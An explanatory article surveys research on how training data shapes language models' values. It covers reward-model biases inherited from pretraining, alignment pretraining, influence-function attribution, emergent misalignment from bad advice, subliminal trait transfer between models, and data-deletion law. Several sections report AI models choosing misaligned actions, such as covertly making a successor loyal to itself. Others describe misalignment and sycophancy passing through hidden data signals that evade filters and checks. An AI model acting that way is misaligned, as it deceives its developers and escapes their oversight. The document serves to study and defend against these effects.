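To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers can give different base models the same later training. Reward models, which also start from a pretrained model, are convenient for this. In an earlier study, researchers had ten reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of them on the same comparisons, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

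Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 prompts instead of three. Half the prompts were about the best thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The difference is one of degree, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words (3.7 and 2.3 on average, compared with 5 and none for the Gemma-based models).

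The researchers found the same gap in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before either had learned from any comparisons. In all 21 pairings of chat versions from the two families, "Freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model and "Love" of the Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped changing. Other runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The gap shrank with more data, but closing much of it took about 100,000 comparisons.

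Two results show that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 comparisons they still clearly differed from the other two families. A large gap also remained between two published reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a loss term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

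These experiments leave some doubt about how persistent the bias is. The test answers are single words, and the researchers trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights fixed. Training all the weights might close the gap sooner.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values. Christian and colleagues seem to contradict them because the two groups varied different things. Bhatia and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data and measured how far each model moved from its starting point, and they say they did not study pretraining. Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the later training fixed. Both effects could appear in answers to a question about banning cars. SFT on neutral conversations might make two models much more neutral but leave a difference between them that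 dates from pretraining.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their training text, so comparing them can't show which text mattered. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours to train. The web contains a good deal of writing about AI systems that deceive or escape their makers, and the researchers suspected that a model learns from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

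The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus a small share, about 1%, of machine-written documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's. To test each model, the researchers told it that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers intended. In one example, the model is designing its own successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the current model.

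| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics covered by the added documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better evidence because the researchers generated no documents from its questions. They generated the added documents from the first column's questions, so a model could have learned those answers directly. On the last column's questions, the well-behaved examples still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but the misbehaving examples had no effect. The harm from misbehaving examples is therefore less certain than the benefit of well-behaved ones.

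All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned it well. A text's effect on the base model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the finished model.

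Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After SFT and DPO, models made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time when the examples came late, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. The researchers acknowledge that they used small models, simple two-way choices, and a single training run for each condition.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few fine-tuning examples can largely override such early influence. During *midtraining*, a late part of base training between general pretraining and SFT, they trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented shipping world, in which dispatchers follow a fair-trading charter even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and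 the highest profit called for the same ship. In a later test where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favored profit over the charter, the figure was 13%.

Tice and colleagues' later training contained no such opposition. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, and rarely about an AI deceiving its developers. This probably explains much of the difference, since what a model absorbs early lasts where later examples are ambiguous or don't address it, but a few clear examples can override it. In conversation, the two versions of the shipping model still described and endorsed the charter about equally. Questions about a value, like those Bhatia and colleagues ask, could therefore miss a change that appears only in a model's behavior.

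### Estimating the effect of one example

Once developers know the stage, they can search its data for the examples responsible. The ideal measure is the *leave-one-out effect*, which is how the model's answers change when it is retrained without one example. Measuring this would take a full retraining for each example. An *influence function* estimates the effect from the finished model, without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

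In a minimal example, suppose the training data are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − z)² for each data point z. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 10.

To estimate the effect of deleting 30, give it a weight *w* that starts at 1 and imagine lowering it slightly. The mean is then

θ(w) = (20 + 30w) / (4 + w)

At w = 1 the slope of this formula is 4. The influence function treats the slope as constant down to w = 0, so it predicts that deleting 30 will lower the mean by 4, to 6. The mean of the remaining numbers is 5, so the actual drop is 5. The estimate is too small because the slope grows from 4 to 6.25 as the weight shrinks.

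Nobody needs the formula for the mean to get the estimate. The general rule uses only quantities from the finished model:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of examples, ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the deleted example, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the finished model. For the number 30, the gradient is 10 − 30 = −20 and the curvature is 1, which gives −20/5 = −4.

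With a million data points instead of five, the rule would predict the effect of deleting one point with almost no error. The effect of deleting several at once is harder to predict. In the five-point example, the rule predicts that deleting 8 changes the mean by +0.4 and deleting 30 changes it by −4, for a total of −3.6. The remaining points, 2, 4 and 6, have a mean of 4, so the actual change is −6.

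For a language model, the developer wants to know how deleting a document z would affect a particular answer z′, such as "Yes, cities should ban cars". One more multiplication turns the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on that answer. Leaving out the constant 1/n, the influence score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

A positive score predicts that deleting the document would make the answer less likely. The documents with the highest scores are the suspects.

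### What goes wrong in a large model

For a model with 7 billion weights, H is a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, far too large to store, so researchers use shortcuts. The crudest one leaves H out and checks whether the two gradients point the same way. A more careful one, K-FAC, approximates the curvature layer by layer with much smaller tables, and EK-FAC is a refined version of it.

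Better arithmetic would not remove every problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a point where any small change to the weights would raise the loss. Developers usually stop training language models before that point. The standard fixes make the formula usable, but they also make its results a less faithful estimate of the leave-one-out effect. That effect can itself change because of chance differences between two training runs.

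Checking the scores is difficult too, since nobody knows the true causes of a behaviour in ordinary training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) avoids this problem by planting harmful examples and counting how many of them a method ranks near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues instead compared small models trained on the full data with ones trained after removing every sentence that had a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. This let them confirm that a model had learned the pattern from those sentences before testing whether influence scores could find them. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they often lacked the pattern or fact.

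Attempts to trace facts to the training documents that support them have had modest success. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which the documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones only 30–55% of the time. In another study, a keyword search found such documents better than an influence method did. Values have no keywords as distinctive as a city's name, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to trace.

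Different methods can also identify different training examples as the source of the same behavior. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This would matter in a dispute between a publisher and an AI company over whose texts had shaped a model. The surest check is to delete the identified examples and retrain the model, which takes a lot of computation even in research. It took about 5,700 processor-hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

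### Planted culprits and ordinary values

Rosser and Lee (2026) ran this check on both planted and ordinary behaviours in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*. For the planted case, they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They used several methods to rank all 12,000 examples, deleted the top 6,000 in each ranking and trained again.

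| Method of choosing what to delete | Share of the bad advice deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of the model's internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97% | 0.0% |

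All the methods beat choosing examples at random, and having a language model read the examples solved the problem completely. The influence function found more of the bad advice than the similarity method did but reduced the harm much less, so the number of bad examples found is only a rough measure of success.

They then studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned a base version of Olmo 3 on 25,000 of its own SFT examples and chose seven tendencies of the resulting model, including a liberal lean, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Deleting the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest generally worked no better than deleting 10% at random, and deleting 25% was not much better. The model still validated feelings just as often, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or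 "concern", so deleting 10% should have been more than enough to remove them all.

Refusing harmful requests was the exception, since deleting the top-ranked examples reduced refusals. Training a model on coding problems alone did not make it refuse more, but adding the top-ranked 25% of examples brought refusals back. Training on coding problems alone did produce the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, although those problems contain little politics.

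The experiment scaled down the real training by using LoRA and a small sample of the data. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed a test for usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. Deleting data might have a different effect in a full-size run.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that influence scores can be informative but still of little use for removing a learned behavior. They trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence lowered the rate to 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%, so the ranking clearly reflected real differences in the examples' effects. But training on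 a random 5% of the data made the model about as misaligned as training on the full set, so deleting even a well-chosen fifth left far more bad advice than was needed to produce the misalignment.

### Why a short list of culprits can fail

The five numbers show part of the reason. If all five had been 10, the mean would still be 10, and deleting any one of them would not change it. Every influence score would be zero, even though the numbers together determine the mean completely. Similarly, if thousands of supportive answers teach a model the same stance, any one of them can be removed without changing that stance, so a method that tests one deletion at a time will not identify any of them as a cause.

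A value can also come from many small contributions that do add up. Imagine 10,000 examples that each raise a model's support for a car ban by 0.00004, for a total of 0.4. Even with a perfect ranking of the examples by influence, deleting the top 100 would lower support by only 0.004. The developer would have to delete thousands of examples, and the model would also lose whatever else it learned from them.

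The value may instead come from an earlier stage. Rosser and Lee think that midtraining had already taught Olmo 3 to imitate an assistant with many of these tendencies, and that SFT only made the imitation more consistent. Just starting the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay" moved its answers towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some tendencies it closed the whole gap. Deletion also worked somewhat better when they began from a version of Olmo 3 without midtraining. If a value does come from an earlier stage, the developer won't find its source in the SFT data and has to reconsider which stage produced it.

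Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes an experiment that compares deleting training examples with replacing their answers. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when it reads a recent document. Researchers trained its base version on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. The doubt appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals. The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on just these prompts removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

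The examples the researchers found did matter, but deleting them did not remove the habit. Google DeepMind's team think the model still learns it from related behaviour in the remaining answers, whereas replacing the examples shows the model something else to do. They are unsure whether the remaining answers have this effect because they imply the same character or because they contain milder versions of the habit. They also point out that standard attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples, so they suit a behaviour that depends on a few examples, but not one that any large enough part of the data would produce.

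### Predicting a change from the whole dataset

Every behaviour has a highest-scoring training example, even if no single example matters. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives the case of Olmo 3, which learned during DPO to go along with a user's delusions. The top-ranked comparison favoured compliance over refusal, which seems to explain the behaviour. But the lowest-ranked comparison favoured refusal, and the ranking doesn't show why that one and others like it didn't outweigh those favouring compliance.

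The study therefore tries to predict, before training, which values a whole dataset will strengthen. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. For each comparison, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's, then average the results over the dataset. They build a similar list for each value from answers that express it strongly and answers that express it weakly. The more closely the two lists point in the same direction, the more the researchers expect that value to rise in the ranking.

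For most of the models they tried, the predictions were better than chance, but the authors call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of the success may come from predicting only whether the model will refuse more or less. Still, the method can detect some changes that the text's subject matter doesn't reveal. For example, training on faulty computer code lowered some safety-related values, and the activations predicted this moderately well when a comparison of the texts' meanings did not. A random 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as all of it, which fits the idea of diffuse influence, where the signal is spread so widely that almost any sample contains it.

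Like Movva and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find readable features that separate preferred from rejected answers, so that a developer can review them before training. To test ways of blocking a trait, they planted it in 5% of the prompts at both SFT and DPO. For broad, diffuse traits, removing the words that expressed the trait was less reliable than methods that acted on the reward, the prompt or the model's activations.

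The dataset alone is not enough to predict how training will change a model. The method in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* predicted that DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF would make Olmo 3 safer, because the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones. Olmo 3 became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself, and training pulled it towards them. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that models from different families became misaligned after training on the same bad advice, but that the most influential examples differed between models. The examples that most influence one model may therefore be a poor guide to those that influence another.

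## What a model inherits from a teacher model

Gemini 3 Flash learned to doubt the year from another model's answers, including ones that mentioned no date. A model's answers may therefore pass on its tendencies even when those answers are about something else. Other researchers had already isolated this effect, which they call *subliminal learning*, by giving a teacher model a trait and having it write data with no visible connection to that trait.

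### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model an instruction saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the owl instruction. Afterwards, they asked the student about its favourite animal, wording the question in many different ways.

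The student named owls far more often than before. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published study, GPT-4.1 students gave the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. This control is needed because fine-tuning on lists of numbers could change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preference.

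Computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems also passed on traits. More worryingly, students of a misaligned model gave harmful answers even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues looked for traces of the traits in the data, but neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples, could reliably detect them. Better evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning is that lists written by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. A message with an ordinary meaning should affect both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits its claim to teachers and students with the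 same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theorem shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student and teacher both start with weights θ₀, and training on some trait moves the teacher slightly, to θ₀ + D. A small change *d* in the weights changes a model's outputs on the training prompts by about J·d, where J is a table of slopes with one row for each output and one column for each weight.

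The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by J·D. If the loss is half the squared difference, the student's first gradient step is

s = η · Jᵀ · J · D

The inner product of this step with D shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

D · s = η · |J·D|²

A square is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher. The square is zero only if the trait made no difference to the outputs on those prompts.

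For example, a model might have two weights and one output, a score for writing the number 7, with a slope of 1 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. If training the teacher to love owls raises its second weight by 0.4, its score for 7 rises by 0.2. With η = 1, a student that imitates this score changes its weights by (0.2, 0.1). The inner product of this change with D, which is (0, 0.4), is 0.04, or 0.2 squared. The student's second weight moves towards the teacher's, although the training data covers only the number 7.

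The student also changed its first weight, which the teacher never did. If a model's liking for owls depends only on the second weight, the student's has increased. If it depends on the second weight minus the first, the student's has fallen by 0.1, even though the teacher's rose by 0.4. The theorem is about the weights as a whole, so it can't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. It also describes one small step, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

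If the student starts from different weights, it has a different table of slopes, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. The formula then no longer contains a square, so the inner product can be negative. The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher in the main experiment had only an extra instruction, so its weights were identical to the student's.

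Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeated this using a network with several spare outputs besides the ten for digits. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, starting from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, and afterwards it recognised digits with accuracy well above chance. The angle between the student's first step and D predicted how much would pass to the student, with a correlation of about 0.95. The angle did not reliably predict this in pretrained language models.

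### The dispute over LoRA

Researchers have since disagreed about when subliminal learning happens. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which adds weights as pairs of thin tables that are multiplied together. The width of these tables, called the *rank*, limits how many independent directions the model's weights can change in.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students at many LoRA ranks. Subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no effect in three models when they trained all the weights.

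The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen's short standard instruction begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Nief and colleagues used this instruction while training a student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. When tested with the same instruction, the student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time. With an empty instruction, it did so 12.9% of the time, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. For cats and eagles, the researchers recovered most of the effect by switching on the LoRA weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen". Switching them on everywhere except that word produced very little of the effect.

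Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest-rank students picked up the trait most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning and every rank they tested transferred the trait strongly.

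At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists transferred the trait less strongly than two passes over 25,800, so repetition did not make up for having fewer lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set, but that with more lists it is simpler to learn a single change that fits them all, and that this change includes the trait. On this account, low ranks would also strengthen the transfer, because they leave less room for memorising. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting point strengthened it too, so training cautiously in this way does not protect the student.

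LoRA therefore does not cause the effect, though it does make the effect appear with much less data. A dependence on prompts has not been ruled out. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same standard instruction they had used in training, and Nief and colleagues also found strong transfer under that condition. A developer who tests a student under only one instruction could miss a trait that appears under another.

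### Teachers of a different origin

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia, a family of small research models. They also found it between models that did not share a starting point. For each pairing, they tried many training settings and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The table gives the share of runs that produced such a student and, for those runs only, the median rise in the animal's probability.

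| Pythia teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance can't explain the last row. About 950 of its 5,010 runs (19%) showed transfer, whereas randomly relabelling the students and controls produced more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. But the effect is small, and the typical run was weaker than the median suggests, because the median covers only that 19%. The strongest Pythia results between different models also tended to come from long training that damaged the student's general language ability. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, was similarly rare and weak, appearing in 14% of runs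 with a median gain of 2.5 points.

A second method gave more consistent results. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. This method passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities that develop at different points in pretraining.

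These results show that a student model can inherit a teacher's traits without sharing its base model, though sharing one greatly increases the risk. A student from another model family is less likely to inherit them, particularly if it learns only from numbers the teacher generated.

### What carries the trait

One proposal is that traits pass from teacher to student through a small set of *divergence tokens*. Two teachers with different favourite animals would continue most number lists identically, but at a few positions one would write a 4 where the other would write a 7. Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving these positions out of the loss removed most of the transfer, according to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026). Similarly, in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens accounted for about 67% of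 the total difference that an owl preference made to a sequence's token probabilities.

This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a number like 4 can make a student prefer owls. Blank and colleagues propose that the owl instruction acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. They estimated the vector by averaging the difference between the activations with and without the instruction. When they added it to a model without the instruction, the data that model produced passed on the preference. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher while it generated the data prevented nearly all the transfer. Training gave the student a similar vector, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the student's acquired preference.

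The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. Adding vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to Qwen did not change its stated favourite animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. A vector that fits one model's internal representation usually fits another's badly, which would explain why a shared base model helps so much. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not account for the whole effect.

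The frequency of each number is a simpler carrier. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists preserved neither the teacher's ordering nor its response to the prompt, yet they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier tests on larger chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies, which leaves their overall frequencies unchanged, removed most of the effect, so how much frequencies matter depends on the model.

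Madl points out that these explanations are compatible. A vector inside the teacher could change a few of its choices between almost equally likely numbers, and those choices would change the frequencies. A student built on the same base model could then reduce its loss by learning the vector.

### From owls to values

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a value. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that lists from an instructed teacher passed on even a simple preference in only one of four models, and did not pass on the statement "AI is superior to humans".

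Traits can also transfer imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 traits from a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how training changed the student's probability for all 30. A teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

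The student may even acquire the topic without the attitude, so a student that merely brings up car bans more often has not inherited its teacher's value. When Amjith and colleagues instructed a teacher to hate cats, its students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%). The original model did so in 8%. An image generator also drew more cats when it used a student of either teacher to interpret its prompts. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 3% of answers if their teacher hated it and 65% if their teacher loved it.

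*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a value can pass from teacher to student. The researchers trained two versions of the same Qwen model to make opposite choices when pursuing a business goal risked harming people. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that both could answer correctly. They used these answers to train students built on other base models. In new scenarios, a Granite student avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time if it had learned from the harm-avoiding teacher, and 28.1% if it had learned from the harm-accepting one. For a Qwen2.5 student, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%.

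Mistral teachers produced a weaker effect, and Granite teachers produced almost none. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, so they inherited a particular way of weighing harm against business goals more than a general attitude to safety. Written answers can probably carry a tendency in more ways than lists of numbers can, which may be why this tendency passed between model families. Training on ordinary task data can also shift a model's answers to opinion surveys.

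### Filtering what a teacher writes

Deleting every mention of a trait from the training data is not enough to keep a student model from learning it, because the student can learn the trait from data that never mentions it. In one of Madl's experiments, students learned from a teacher's token probabilities with the teacher's favoured name left out of the loss. Their probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. A language model's output layer represents some tokens similarly, so raising the probability of tokens similar to the name also raises the probability of the name.

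Checking the meaning of the training text doesn't prevent the transfer either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes teachers that paraphrased sentences, including some that contradicted their preference for a particular animal. A language model filtered out unfaithful paraphrases, yet preferences for dolphins and eagles still passed to the students. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers, but the difference between the students remained, and the rewriting model could add a shift of its own.

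In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tried banning the characters that revealed a teacher's trait. A teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned 8 there, it wrote too many 3s as the third digit, and when they banned those 3s, it wrote too many 8s in their place. A new excess appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of trait and format, but never with neutral instructions. Teachers that had acquired the trait through fine-tuning did not produce these new excesses. For a raven teacher and a snail teacher, the widest ban left 81% of the difference in character frequencies but cut the trait's transfer to students to a quarter of its original level. A ban can therefore help even when the data still look different. Altering the small circuit that wrote the trait into the teacher's output halved the transfer.

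Excluding divergence tokens gives partial protection. Tang and Yen excluded about 2% of positions, which reduced the gap between their two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6 points and between their Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of random positions did not reduce the gaps comparably. The benefit may shrink with more data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), excluding the first divergence token in each example removed 45% of the effect with 10,000 examples but only 16% with 60,000.

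Some data can pass on a trait even if no teacher with that trait wrote any of it. Feng and colleagues describe *logit-linear selection*, which starts from an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. The method scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's preference for the preferred answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student model a preference for owls. In this setting, a larger β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, made the transfer stronger.

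A careful reader can detect some of these effects. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a preference, such as a favourite country, answers ordinary requests, and a filter removes answers that hint at it. The student still picks up the preference, which can cross between model families, but Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces in the text that people and language models can often spot. Another defence, *inoculation prompting*, puts the instruction that produces the trait into the student's training examples. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing preventive methods like this one require knowing the trait in advance.

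### Deleting a source that has descendants

Suppose the essayist's forty essays helped to train model A, and another company then trained model B on A's answers to maths problems. Deleting the essays and retraining A would not change B. A search of B's training data would not find the essays, and an influence function applied to B could at best identify maths answers. To remove the essays' influence exactly, someone would have to retrain A without them, use the new A to regenerate the answers, retrain B on those, and repeat the process for every model trained on B's output.

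Forty essays would probably have almost no effect on B's view of car bans. A source that changed A a lot, such as a fine-tuning set that made it misaligned, poses a greater risk. The experiments on numbers also concern preferences and broad tendencies rather than an author's wording. But facts and wording may be passed on too, since Zhao and Zhong cite research in which distillation passed on information about memorised examples that the student had never seen.

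Later training may not remove what a student model inherited from its teacher. Tang and Yen trained their students further with preference optimisation, which made them more harm-avoiding. But the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the original, unmodified model. Distillation can also help developers make forgetting last, if the teacher no longer shows the unwanted content and the student starts from fresh weights.

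If the trait is unknown, examining B itself may reveal more than reading its data. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's weights into the words those changes made more likely, and identified the trait of nearly every student. The method requires the student's original weights for comparison. Traits that depend on the situation are harder to find. Madl transferred a tendency to agree with users' false statements, at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and four checks missed it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* recommends that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data came from. For a deletion request, this means recording which model, and which version of it, wrote each part of a training set.

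## What the law requires when data must be deleted

A deletion request can concern the stored copies of someone's data, the model trained on them, or the model's answers. The essayist who wants forty essays deleted may have a legal claim over the stored copies but not over the model or its answers. The developer's obligations depend on which law the essayist invokes and, for the model, on whether its weights legally count as containing the essays.

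### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. The right applies on certain grounds, such as when someone withdraws consent or when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. It has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some research. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more in complex cases.

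The article does not mention AI models. Many machine learning researchers read it as covering trained models as well as training files, but Bogen and colleagues say this reading is still disputed, and that erasing a whole model for one person would probably take the article too far. Retraining is also hard to fit within legal deadlines. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90, while a model like Olmo 3 takes almost two months to train, and other people would ask for deletion in the meantime. A developer could collect requests and retrain once for all of them, but the earliest applicants would have to wait. Some laws make allowances where deletion would take disproportionate effort.

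### When a model contains personal data

If a model contains no personal data, it holds nothing for a person to have erased. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, how to tell. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Regulators should therefore decide case by case. They should treat a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

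- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains the data by questioning the model, whether or not they meant to.

The test covers all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more than a model that only a company's employees can access. An output filter, which blocks certain answers, helps meet the second condition but may not help meet the first, because someone with direct access to the weights can bypass it. Some models fail the test by design, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

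The developer has to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists several kinds of attack that a developer could try on its own model, and adds that resisting one attack doesn't show that the model would resist others. If the evidence does not satisfy the regulator, the developer may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule, regardless of what the weights contain.

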